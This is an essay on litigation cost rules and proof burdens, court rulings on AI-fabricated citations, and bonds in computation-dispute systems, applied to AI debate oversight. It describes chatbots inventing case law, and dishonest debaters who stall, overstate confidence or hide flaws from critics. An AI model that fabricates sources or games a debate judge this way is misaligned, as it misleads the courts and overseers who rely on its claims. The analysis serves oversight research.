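Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, works through an example in which a plaintiff could win $10,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500. Shavell first assumes that both sides care only about their average gain or loss. The plaintiff then sues if the expected award is at least as large as the expected legal costs. If p is the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning, the rules compare as follows:

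| Cost rule | Plaintiff's expected legal costs | Lowest chance of winning at which it sues |
|---|---|---|
| American | $1,000 | 10% |
| English | (1 − p) × $2,500 | 20% |
| One-way, favouring the plaintiff | (1 − p) × $1,000 | About 9% |
| One-way, favouring the defendant | $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,500 | About 22% |

The English rule discourages weak claims and encourages strong ones. Under this rule, a plaintiff with more than a 60% chance of winning expects to pay less than the $1,000 they would pay under the American rule, because the defendant will probably have to pay both sides' costs. This matters most for small claims. For example, a plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $1,200 expects to recover $900 and pay $625 in costs under the English rule. The claim is therefore worth bringing under the English rule but not under the American one.

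The English rule also makes weak claims cheaper to resist. Suppose the plaintiff has only a 5% chance of winning the $10,000. Under the American rule the defendant expects to lose $2,000 at trial, of which $1,500 is its own legal costs. Under the English rule it expects to lose $625. An American defendant might therefore pay to settle a nearly baseless claim. Shavell's model assumes that nobody sues without being willing to go to trial, so it leaves out bluffing. But Shavell adds that the English rule, or a one-way rule favouring defendants, would deter suits brought only for their nuisance value.

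The effect on settlement is less obvious. Suppose the plaintiff has sued and puts its chance of winning at 72%, while the defendant puts it at 50%:

| | American rule | English rule |
|---|---|---|
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $7,200 − $1,000 = $6,200 | $7,200 − $700 = $6,500 |
| Most the defendant will pay | $5,000 + $1,500 = $6,500 | $5,000 + $1,250 = $6,250 |
| Result | They settle | They go to trial |

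Under the English rule, when both sides are optimistic, each expects the other to pay, so a trial looks less expensive to them than it is. In this example, the American rule leads to a trial only if the plaintiff puts its chances of winning at 75% or more, but 70% is enough under the English rule. The English rule can therefore reduce the number of suits but send a larger share of them to trial.

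### Sound claims with uncertain prospects

A true claim can still have a poor chance in court, perhaps because a witness has died or the evidence is hard to follow. Suppose a defendant did wrong a plaintiff, but the plaintiff has only a 45% chance of winning $2,500, with the same legal costs as before. The expected award is $1,125, which covers the $1,000 the plaintiff would spend under the American rule. Under the English rule, the plaintiff's expected costs are $1,375, so the plaintiff drops the claim.

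People who can't afford to lose are more likely to give up. Shavell considers a risk-averse plaintiff who has $5,000 and values wealth by its square root. In the $10,000 suit, this plaintiff needs about a 13.5% chance of winning to sue under the American rule, while a plaintiff indifferent to risk needs 10%. The same calculation for the English rule gives about 29%, instead of 20%. An insurance company that fights hundreds of these cases would hardly notice the risk in any one.

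Under the American rule, each side pays its own legal costs, and under the British rule, the loser also pays the winner's. Bebchuk and Chang (1996) argue in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* that neither rule leads plaintiffs to make the right decisions about whether to sue when they can't be sure of the outcome. Frivolous suits can be worth bringing when legal costs are small compared with the amount at stake, and sound suits can be unprofitable when costs are large. They study rules under which the loser pays the winner's costs only if it loses by a wide margin.

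The invented figures below show how such a rule can separate the two kinds of claim. The sound claim, for $2,500, has a 10% chance of winning by a wide margin, 35% of winning narrowly, 50% of losing narrowly and 5% of losing badly. The weak claim, for $20,000, has a 6% chance of winning narrowly, 14% of losing narrowly and 80% of losing badly. Legal costs are the same as in Shavell's example.

| | Expected award | Expected costs, American rule | Expected costs, English rule | Expected costs, margin rule |
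|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but uncertain claim | $1,125 | $1,000 (sues) | $1,375 (gives up) | $975 (sues) |
| Weak claim for a large sum | $1,200 | $1,000 (sues) | $2,350 (gives up) | $2,200 (gives up) |

The American rule lets both claims through, the English rule stops both, and the margin rule stops only the weak one. The margin rule works because a party that loses badly is less likely to have believed in its case when it sued, as Katz explains. Rule 11 and the patent rule work roughly this way.

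A margin rule also gives the parties something new to argue about. Lawyers have put considerable effort into disputing Rule 11 penalties, which is one reason Katz doubts that margin rules add little to legal spending. Katz also thinks it would be more efficient to separate what the loser pays from what the winner receives. For example, a court could fine a party for a terrible case without giving the money to its opponent. This would remove the winner's incentive to exaggerate how bad the loser's case was, but Katz warns that such schemes may be the hardest to administer.

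### Loser-pays rules raise spending

Making the loser pay both sides' legal costs usually leads the two sides to spend more in total on each case. It raises the stakes by adding the legal bills to what each side can win or lose. It also makes each extra hour of a lawyer's time seem less expensive, since the other side may end up paying for it. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, an extra dollar of legal work costs the plaintiff 10 cents on average and the defendant 90 cents. The rule therefore adds to the advantage of the side that is already more likely to win.

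The effect of the English loser-pays rule on legal spending depends on what decides cases. Katz describes a model by Charles Plott in which the rule has no effect on spending if the outcome depends only on things the parties can't control, but raises spending without limit if the outcome depends only on their efforts. By the same logic, charging the loser would work better in a debate whose judge can reliably recognise a flaw than in one whose judge rewards whoever argues hardest.

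In an earlier simulation based on data from a University of Wisconsin survey of lawsuits, Katz estimated that switching from the American rule to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%. Limits on what the winner can recover would reduce the increase.

### What happened in Florida

From 1980 to 1985, Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice suits. The state's medical association had supported the change. The law's original supporters helped repeal it after several expensive and well-publicised verdicts for plaintiffs. The law also excused insolvent parties from paying the winner's costs, so a doctor who won against an insolvent plaintiff couldn't recover those costs.

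Edward Snyder and James Hughes used insurance companies' records to compare claims filed before, during and after the experiment. In their first study, published in 1990, plaintiffs dropped 54% of claims early, compared with 44% under the American rule. Defendants spent significantly more on each case, by amounts consistent with Katz's simulation. Claims that plaintiffs did not drop were more likely to go to trial than similar claims under the American rule. But the dropped claims were often the kind that tends to go to trial, so Snyder and Hughes concluded that the rule had made trials less frequent overall, but total legal spending still rose.

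Hughes and Snyder (1995) found in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* that under the English rule, plaintiffs won more often at trial, juries awarded more, and settlements were larger. Katz reports that the average judgment in cases that went to court was $69,390 under the English rule, compared with $25,190 under the American rule. Hughes and Snyder conclude that the claims plaintiffs kept pursuing must have been better on the whole. This would also explain why doctors came to regret the law.

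The results show that the English rule changed which claims survived, but they don't show that it removed mainly false ones. The average award would also rise if the prospect of higher costs deterred people with minor injuries, as Hughes and Snyder acknowledge. And plaintiffs would win more often if people with true but uncertain claims gave up. Researchers can't easily use court records to tell these people from those who gave up because they had invented something.

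Other evidence on settlement is mixed. In a 1988 laboratory experiment, pairs of students at the University of Wyoming bargained over tokens exchangeable for cash. If they failed to agree, a random draw divided the tokens and the experimenters fined them 40% of the tokens' value. Students settled more often when the loser of the draw paid the whole fine than when they split it. But the experimenters had told them the odds of the draw, which ruled out the optimism that leads to trials in Shavell's model. A 1989 study of federal cases found fewer settlements under the English rule, although only a few of its cases fell under that rule, and those came from specialised areas of law.

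One-way shifting may not attract as many extra claims as its critics fear. A 1976 statute entitled plaintiffs to recover their legal fees if they won suits over violations of their constitutional rights. A study published in 1988 found little sign that the statute led to more of these suits. More of the suits went to trial, though, and plaintiffs won a smaller share, which suggests that the rule mainly led plaintiffs to hold out for better settlements. The estimated effects were small, and some courts had already shifted fees in these cases before the statute passed.

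Katz reviewed the research on fee shifting in 1998 and found few firm conclusions. Fee shifting raises spending per case and discourages litigation by people who have weak claims or dislike risk. It was unclear whether fee shifting led to more settlements or reduced total legal spending.

### Paying for a document search

Some of the largest costs arise long before a verdict. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during *discovery*, and the side that receives the demand normally pays for the search. Katz notes that a party can send a standard list of questions at little cost that takes its opponent a great deal of work to answer. The opponent can also run up costs by resisting requests that would be easy to meet.

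The best-known case on dividing these costs is Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, a sex discrimination suit in New York. Laura Zubulake wanted emails that the bank had kept only on backup tapes. Judge Shira Scheindlin first ordered the bank to restore and search five tapes at its own expense, to find out what they contained and what the work cost. The sample turned up relevant emails. In 2003 the judge ordered the bank to search the remaining tapes and Zubulake to pay a quarter of the estimated $166,000 cost of restoring and searching them. The bank had to pay its own lawyers to review the results.

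When dividing the cost, the judge gave most weight to how closely the request targeted relevant information and whether Zubulake could have found it elsewhere. Since 2015, Rule 26(c) of the federal rules has explicitly allowed a judge protecting a party from an excessive demand to allocate the expense. The committee that drafted the change said the party answering a demand should still ordinarily pay.

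If a critic could demand support for every step of a 64-step report, it could place the same kind of burden on an honest claimant. Charging the critic for all its demands would discourage reasonable ones too, especially if the critic had a small budget. As with the sample in Zubulake, the claimant could instead support a few steps at its own expense. The critic would then pay part of the cost of supporting more steps only if the sample gave little reason to continue.

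### Who has to produce the evidence

Assigning the burden of proof to one side can reduce legal costs even if neither side reimburses the other. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) considers a suit in which both sides know what the evidence shows but the court doesn't. Under the paper's assumptions, only the side with the burden presents evidence, and only when the evidence supports it. The other side has no reason to present any, because it will win anyway if the evidence is in its favour, and presenting unfavourable evidence can only hurt it.

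The plaintiff should therefore have the burden if

chance that the claim is true × plaintiff's cost of showing it < chance that the claim is false × defendant's cost of showing that

Plaintiffs in civil courts generally have to prove most of their case, and Hay and Spier explain this rule by comparing the average cost of presenting evidence when each side has the burden. Suppose a plaintiff accuses someone of negligence, and people in the defendant's position are careful 90% of the time. It would cost the plaintiff $1,500 to prove negligence and the defendant $1,000 to prove care. If the plaintiff has the burden, the average cost is 10% of $1,500, or $150. If the defendant has it, the average is 90% of $1,000, or $900. So the plaintiff should have the burden, even though the plaintiff's evidence costs more.

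What the court already knows can reverse the result. Hay and Spier give the example of a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient. If careless surgeons are 20 times as likely as careful ones to do this, the chance that this surgeon was careless rises from 10% to about 69%. The average cost is then about $1,030 with the burden on the patient and $310 with the burden on the surgeon. With these costs, the burden should move to the surgeon once careless surgeons are more than six times as likely as careful ones to make the mistake. Courts often require the surgeon to present evidence in such cases, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

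Easier access to evidence can also justify moving the burden of proof. In a suit over an unpaid debt, the defendant has to prove payment, because anyone who has paid can produce a receipt. Taxpayers have to support their figures in the US Tax Court because they have the records. If a warehouse returns damaged goods, courts presume that the warehouse was negligent, since it can more easily find out what happened.

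Hay and Spier point out that a plaintiff's decision to sue may not be good evidence that the claim is true, particularly if the defendant has the burden of proof. The defendant would then pay something to avoid the expense of proving its innocence, so a plaintiff with a false claim has a reason to sue and hope for a settlement.

A defendant's silence can be good evidence against them. Suppose the defendant has an undisputed video of what happened and expects to lose without it. If they don't show it, the court can conclude that the video is damaging. This reasoning holds whatever the standard of proof for liability, but only if the defendant has the video and knows what is on it.

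For the same reason, the model doesn't transfer directly to the 64-step report. Suppose one report in a hundred contains a fabrication. If both sides knew which one, the critic should have the burden unless demonstrating the flaw took more than 99 times as much work as showing that a report is sound. But a critic that doesn't know has to search all hundred reports, while the claimant would have to support the 99 sound ones. Giving the critic the burden then has an advantage only if searching a report takes less work than supporting one, leaving aside the work of checking that support. Hay and Spier make a similar comparison for courts. A court that investigates for itself has to gather evidence in every case because it doesn't know beforehand what it will find.

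Their formula also takes people's behaviour as given. In their model, the burden doesn't affect how careful people are as long as the legal standard of care is sensible, both sides know the evidence, and presenting it costs little compared with the stakes. In a separate article, Hay extends the analysis to the decision to sue, settlement, and litigants who are unsure whether the claim is sound.

In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) treats lawsuits mainly as a way to influence behaviour outside court. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden of proof on the other party has the greatest effect on that conduct. In a debate about whether the claimant fabricated something, this result would favour giving the critic the burden, even if the claimant could supply the evidence more easily.

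### How strong the evidence must be

A court needs a rule for how much evidence is enough, as well as for who must present it. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) finds surprisingly little justification for this 50% threshold and suspects that much of its appeal comes from the lack of any other obvious number.

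Kaplow points out that nobody would choose medical treatments this way. A doctor has to weigh a treatment's effect on patients who have the disease against its effect on those who don't. If it gives a sick patient nine more healthy years and takes one year from a healthy patient, it is worth giving whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. Kaplow says decisions about the future, such as whether to approve a drug, should work in much the same way.

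When a court judges something that has already happened, its evidence threshold also affects what people do next. A low threshold deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them, an effect Kaplow calls *chilling*. For instance, doctors who fear mistaken verdicts may avoid high-risk patients. A low threshold makes sense when the harmful acts are very damaging, they are easy to deter, and few useful activities are at risk. Courts should require very strong evidence when all three conditions are reversed.

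Demanding stronger evidence can lead courts to punish more innocent people if it weakens deterrence. Suppose 1,000 harmful acts each lead to an investigation, and 5% of investigations end with the wrong person held liable, for a total of 50 mistakes. A stricter threshold might reduce the rate to 4%, but if harmful acts then rise to 1,500, there will be 60 mistakes. These numbers are invented, and Kaplow argues only that such an outcome is plausible.

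Both kinds of decision occur in AI oversight. When a developer uses a verdict as a training reward, its effect on the model's later claims matters most. Chilling would mean that the model avoids true claims that are hard to support. Deciding whether to act on a finished report is closer to the doctor's choice, and depends on how much harm would come from trusting a false report or ignoring a true one. A sensible threshold for training could therefore be quite wrong for deciding whether to use a report.

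Kaplow acknowledges that the data needed to set a threshold this way are rarely available. Courts can't easily find out how many people a rule has deterred or how many useful acts it has prevented. A developer may be able to learn more by training copies of the same model under several thresholds and comparing how often they fabricate and how often they withhold something true. To make that comparison, it would need questions whose answers it already knows.

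## Who pays when a court filing cites invented cases

In March 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers questioned whether the decisions existed, and the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* eventually fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Rulings in the many similar cases since then show how courts divide the cost of refuting AI fabrications. In these disputes, the claimant is the side that files the fake citation, even if it is the side being sued, and the critic is its opponent.

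### What it takes to refute a citation

Refuting a citation to a nonexistent case can be almost as quick as producing one with a chatbot, which takes seconds. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla looked up a decision that a lawyer had cited by volume and page and found an unrelated criminal appeal there. A case's absence from a legal database is strong evidence that it was invented, but not proof. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026), the litigator Tamara Barago therefore suggests checking the court's docket as well.

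A made-up quotation from a real case takes a little longer to refute, because someone has to open the decision and search for the quotation. A text search also refutes the quotations that AI critics invented in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Real cases cited for a claim they don't support take the longest, because the checker has to read them. One brief cited a California decision as penalising lawyers who file a second motion without new facts. The decision actually concerned penalties for a frivolous complaint, so searching it for "sanctions" would have seemed to confirm the citation.

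An opponent who exposes a fake still has to find out what the law is, because the statement it was cited to support may be true. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal, Lagesen (2026) describes how one opponent's lawyer searched for quotations that didn't exist, reread cases looking for rulings they didn't contain, and did further research to make sure she had understood the law correctly. A federal judge in Mississippi has called the difference between the two sides' work a "creation-response imbalance".

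### Noland v. Land of the Free

The best-known ruling on who pays is the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025). Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over wages and commissions, and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief on appeal that contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, 21 of them made up by AI. Most of the cases were real, so an opponent who checked only whether they existed would have missed most of the fakes.

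Mostafavi hadn't read the cases cited in the brief. James Mixon, managing attorney of the court that decided the case, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, which should have caught each other's errors. The fabricated cases still ended up in the filing.

The property owners' lawyer didn't notice either, and answered the appeal as if the authorities were genuine. The judges found the fabrications themselves and ordered Mostafavi to explain. He said he hadn't known AI could invent legal authority. The judges accepted that he hadn't meant to deceive them, but held that the appeal was frivolous and fined him $10,000, payable to the court. Earlier fines for frivolous appeals had ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, generally based on what it costs a court to process such an appeal.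 The fine therefore helped pay for the judges' own search.

The property owners asked the court to make Noland pay all their legal fees and costs for the appeal. The court refused to award the fees because the owners hadn't alerted it to the fakes and had apparently learned of them only from its order. They also hadn't submitted a statement of their fees. They did recover the ordinary costs of the appeal, which in California normally exclude lawyers' fees.

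One defence of this refusal is that lawyers who never noticed the fakes can't have spent extra time refuting them. But the court had found the whole appeal frivolous, and the property owners had paid a lawyer to answer all of it, so their lawyer's failure to check seems to have cost them money. LawNext, a legal technology blog, said the ruling may be the first to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's AI fakes. It is a weak precedent for such a duty, though, because the missing statement of fees alone might have defeated the request.

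### No hours, no fees

A New York federal ruling of April 29, 2026 fits the first explanation better. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, the plaintiff's lawyer cited many nonexistent cases in response to two motions to dismiss the suit. Two of the defendants pointed this out in a joint reply. Volokh (2026) reports in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* that Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein then ordered the lawyer to explain why she should not face sanctions.

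A third defendant supported sanctions and asked for its own legal fees only after that order. Gorenstein denied the fees. Barago recounts that there was no evidence that the third defendant's lawyer had spent "any particular amount of hours" on the fabricated citations, and that the defendant's reply hadn't mentioned them. The two defendants who did the searching had already given the court what it needed, so a fee award to the third would not have paid for any refutation.

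### Orders that made the lawyers pay

The largest award came in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Joanne Couvrette's side filed three briefs between January and May 2025 that cited 15 nonexistent cases and attributed eight fabricated quotations to real authorities. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), which quotes the orders in detail, the defendants identified the first two fake cases on April 4 and suggested that AI had hallucinated them. Couvrette's next brief, filed four weeks later, cited six more.

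Couvrette's lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed amended briefs after the defendants threatened a motion under Rule 11, which makes lawyers vouch for what they sign. The new briefs left out the fakes but kept the statements of law that the fakes had been cited to support. In December 2025 Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup", dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently and fined Brigandi $15,500. He charged $500 for each nonexistent case and $1,000 for each false quotation, the rates an Oregon appeals court had set nine days earlier.

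Clarke also made the lawyers pay the defendants' fees, reasoning that a lawyer who knows the price of a fake case might decide it is worth paying. The fees came to $94,704.38, about six times the fine. Brigandi owed 85% of them. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the local lawyer who had sponsored Brigandi's appearance in Oregon owed the other 15%, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. By June 12, 2026, Brigandi still hadn't paid the fine, and in July Couvrette's side appealed later rulings in the case.

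In the Flycatcher case, the fabrications were found by a co-defendant's lawyer, not the opposing party's. A toy company had sued a group of online sellers over its trademarks, and two of them, Affable and Top Experience, filed separate motions to dismiss on June 20, 2025. Within two days, Top Experience's lawyer, Joel MacMull, had found at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations in Affable's brief. He listed them in an email to Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied by asking MacMull to check a new draft, which would have shifted Feldman's own work to MacMull. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge.

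Feldman then submitted two more documents with false citations, one of which was his explanation for the first set. In February 2026 Failla struck Affable's filings and entered default judgment against it, so Affable lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. She also let MacMull apply for fees from Feldman but did not set an amount. The toy company won its judgment because another of its opponents had checked the citations, and the fee application was the only part of the order that could repay the person who did the checking.

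| Case | Who exposed the fakes | Ruling on legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| Noland | The court | Refused |
| Jimenez-Fogarty | Two of the defendants | Refused to a third defendant |
| Williams | The opponent | $8,044.25 |
| Couvrette | The opponents | $94,704.38 |
| Flycatcher | Another defendant's lawyer | Allowed to apply, no sum fixed |

Courts have also shifted fees in Arizona and northern California, according to Barago. The California judge let the lawyer remove the fake citations and refile but barred him from replacing them with real ones, so his side had to argue with whatever support was left. The Arizona judge awarded fees both for finding the fabrications and for arguing the motion about them.

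These sums are poor measures of what refutation costs. In Williams, the $8,044.25 covered about 23 hours of work by a lawyer and her assistant, but they spent most of that time writing an answer to the appeal that they would have had to write anyway. Lagesen and her colleagues awarded the full amount because they had thrown out the original brief, in which six of the nine cited cases didn't support the points they were cited for. The opponent would now have to answer a new brief, and making it pay for both answers would have been unfair. The much larger award in Couvrette presumably reflects months of argument over the attempted cover-up more than the time it took to look up 15 cases.

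The orders also differ on whether clients bear the risk of false citations. Noland's appeal and the appeal in Williams went ahead because the judges saw no sign that the clients knew about the fakes. Affable lost by default even though its lawyer was responsible for the false citations. Couvrette's position was worse than Affable's because she hadn't rebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself.

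### Whether opponents should have to check

Some judges have gone further than Noland and criticised lawyers for missing the other side's fake citations. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a Minneapolis ruling from November 2025, Nuvola v. Wright. The judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations and said that lawyers have a duty to do a basic check of each other's arguments. But the judge didn't punish the lawyer, who had cited nothing false himself. In March 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago said a similar failure was concerning, though less so than the fabrications.

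The argument for such a duty is that the opposing lawyer is already involved in the case, has a reason to check the citations, and should be reading the cited cases anyway before responding. Judges have less time, and fakes can convince them. The ABA Journal reports that in a California insurance case, the court-appointed decision-maker found a brief's authorities persuasive and discovered that they didn't exist only when he looked them up. Willison (2025) links to an account of an appeals court that had to undo a trial judge's order based on fake cases.

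Also in March 2026, a California appeals court imposed a stricter penalty for missing fakes, in a dispute over custody of a dog. A lawyer for one former partner had cited two invented cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer failed to spot them and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. When her client appealed because the order relied on fake law, the appeals court held that he had lost the right to complain. Because this lawyer had herself put the fakes before the judge, the ruling doesn't show that merely overlooking them would have the same effect.

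Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that penalising lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". LawNext points out that before AI, lawyers could fairly safely assume that a case cited by an opponent existed. Fabrications have made that assumption unsafe even when the opponent's filing is honest, and a duty to check would require lawyers to spend time on every opposing filing.

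As a rough estimate, suppose a brief has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to look up and search for quotations. Checking the brief takes two and a half hours, or about $875 at the rate in Williams. If one brief in a hundred contains fakes, opponents spend $87,500 on checking for each brief they catch. If the court then orders the offending lawyer to pay for checking that brief, they recover $875. The clients opposing the 99 honest briefs pay the rest, unless their lawyers would have read the cases anyway. People without lawyers may not be able to do the checking at all.

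This is a reason to prefer Noland's approach over a general duty. A party that is refused fees because it missed the fakes pays its own lawyer, as American litigants normally do. Opponents still have some reason to check, and they can decide when checking is worth the time. But the expected reward is smallest when a filing misrepresents a real case that takes an hour to read, because opponents are least likely to catch that.

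The lawyer who files the brief can usually check its citations with the least effort. That lawyer has to read the cases to use them properly, and a single check before filing could save both the opponent and the judge from searching for them. In Williams, the court let the appeal continue only on the condition that, if the same lawyer wrote the new brief, she certify that she had read every source and verified that it existed. But a certificate is only a promise, and lawyers had already made a similar one by signing the original briefs. Attaching the relevant passage from each case would let the opponent check the citation in minutes, even when the case is real.

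### Whether sanctions have reduced the number of fakes

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. According to Willison, it grew from 116 cases on May 25, 2025 to 168 on July 3, or about 1.3 a day. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that researchers' estimates had passed 1,000 by June 2026. If those researchers counted cases the same way, the total had grown by at least 2.5 a day since the previous July. In October 2026, the Couvrette award was the largest monetary penalty among the database's American entries.

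Sanctions have therefore not visibly reduced the number of cases, and Feldman and Brigandi both filed new fakes even after opponents had caught their first ones. But we can't conclude from the count that sanctions have had no effect. Lawyers probably use AI more than they used to, and judges and opponents probably check citations more carefully. Better checking raises the count even if the number of fakes stays the same.

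The true total is also unknown. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) that the reported decisions were probably a small fraction of all such cases. Many judges don't mention the fakes they find, and most state trial court rulings never reach the main legal databases. To learn whether sanctions work, researchers would need to check a random sample of filings from before and after a court began imposing them, and to know how many of the lawyers had used AI.

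## Payments and penalties inside a debate

A developer can add payments to a debate more easily than a court can add them to a lawsuit, because each payment is only a change to one side's training reward. Researchers have already proposed or used several such payments. Most address a specific problem, such as debates that never end, but they also affect who searches for flaws and who stays quiet.

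### Paying to continue

In early versions of their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that when the rules chose at random which side picked the next claim to examine, a dishonest debater could stall by returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. They introduced *recursion payments*, which deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to accept the deduction. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, that debater chooses the next claim, and if both are, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

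An honest debater with a good argument can afford these payments because it expects to reach a point that the judge will decide in its favour. A debater with a circular argument keeps paying without ever reaching such a point. If it refuses to pay, the judge sees two competing answers and no support for the one that rests on the circular argument.

Recursion payments don't help a critic who doesn't know where the flaw is. In a debate about an obfuscated argument, the critic would pay in every round and probably still end up at a sound step.

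Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters earn points for stating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater will win 98% of the time, so training debaters to win teaches them to be overconfident.

A *proper scoring rule* fixes this by giving debaters their best average score when they state the probability they believe. Under a logarithmic rule, one debater's lead over the other is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

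| Outcome | Chance | Dishonest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | log₂(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.03 bits |
| Claim is false | 2% | log₂(0.0001 / 0.02) ≈ −7.6 bits |
| Average | | about −0.12 bits |

The dishonest debater wins nearly every debate but scores lower on average, so Barnes and Christiano train debaters to maximise expected score rather than share of wins.

This does little against a well-hidden flaw. Suppose one step in a million is wrong and nobody knows which. The critic gives each step a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the claimant gives it one in a billion. The claimant loses on average, but by less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per debate, and the whole loss comes from the one debate in a million that checks the flawed step.

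Kenton and colleagues' penalty for excess words is another such charge. The claimant doesn't receive what the critic loses, and the critic can still go over the limit if the extra words win enough votes. The penalty applies only to visible text, so it can penalize the critic for demonstrating a flaw at length but not for searching for it.

### Deposits on outsourced computation

Outsourced computing has a more developed system of payments for exposing false claims. That system builds on a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client who can't run a large program asks two providers to run it. If their results differ, the client compares their records to find the first step where both started from the same state but ended in different ones, then redoes only that step. The client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest.

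In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapt this to training and running neural networks. The providers send short fingerprints of the network's state at intervals, which narrow the dispute first to one training step and then to one operation within it. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Since two providers do the same work, the total computation at least doubles, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it is less than ten times what running the program once requires. A cryptographic proof that a single provider ran the program correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it.

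This looks like a debate about the 64-step report, except that the critic can search for the error mechanically. An honest provider has run the same program, so it can compare every step with a correct version. The comparison works only if honest runs match exactly. Computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which added about 60% overhead to running or training a small Llama model. But two honest researchers would never write identical 64-step reports, and the first difference between them wouldn't have to be an error.

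Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum, adds deposits to this kind of dispute. Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. About once an hour, a claimant posts Arbitrum One's results to Ethereum, which doesn't redo the calculations. Anyone then has about seven days to dispute the results. BoLD, the dispute system in use since February 2025, narrows a disagreement to a single step, which Ethereum carries out to settle the dispute.

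Arbitrum recognises the problem behind Brandolini's law in its explanation of BoLD. Malicious parties can make unfounded claims that honest parties then have to work to answer. BoLD therefore requires a deposit, or *bond*, of 3,600 ETH to post a result (about $9 million at the price Arbitrum used), and further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH at the finer levels of a dispute. It refunds the bonds of those who backed the correct result and confiscates the rest.

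The bonds are this large partly because a dispute can delay everyone's pending withdrawals by another week. Arbitrum estimated that if all users were trying to withdraw at once, a week's delay would cost them $3.27 million in lost interest on $3.4 billion.

Most of the forfeited money goes to a community treasury, and the honest defenders receive a bounty of only 1%. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that a larger reward could weaken the system, because an attacker could also place the honest bonds and win back what it lost. Defenders also recover their Ethereum fees but not their computing costs, which are small (about $2.50 for the most demanding part of a dispute).

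### What an attack costs the defender

Designers of these systems calculate how much an attacker must spend or risk for each dollar the defender needs. Their figures vary widely:

| Design | Attacker's outlay per dollar of the defender's | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| BoLD as deployed (Arbitrum) | $6.46 | Very high Ethereum fees |
| BoLD, stated target (Arbitrum) | $10 | An attack with $1 billion in bonds requires about $100 million in refundable ones |
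| BoLD with a single level | About $750 | An attacker with 3 million ETH |
| A cheaper single-level design | About $3,000 | The same attacker |

The last two rows come from Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, who also shows how the size of the bond determines the ratio. Suppose an attacker has a budget T, each false claim requires a bond B, and answering one claim costs the defender P. The attacker can make T/B false claims, so the defender needs at most

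(T/B) × P + B

The last term is the defender's own bond. A small bond lets the attacker make many claims, while a large one is hard for the defender to raise. The total the defender needs is lowest when B = √(TP), where it equals 2√(TP). With T at 3 million ETH and P at 1.3, that is about 4,000 ETH. If the attacker's budget were four times larger, this total would only double.

In the version now in use, raising the ratio to 1,000 would take a bond of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion. Arbitrum considers that unreasonable because honest parties, though they can pool their money, have to post the same bond as attackers.

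Very low bonds also have a drawback. The suggested bond in Dave, a rival system, is 3 ETH, and Shoup points out that a single false claim could then delay withdrawals by 1.75 days. Shoup first put the harm at about 200 ETH, assuming that everyone wanted to withdraw, but later estimated 1.4 ETH for typical withdrawals and 24 ETH for an attack timed to delay an unusually large one. The right bond therefore depends on which harm the designer wants to prevent.

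An attacker could also try to stop the defender from answering by outbidding it for space on Ethereum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that a defender needs at least $12 million to withstand this when the attacker could steal about $10 billion. A debate with fixed turns doesn't have this problem, because neither side can buy the other's turn.

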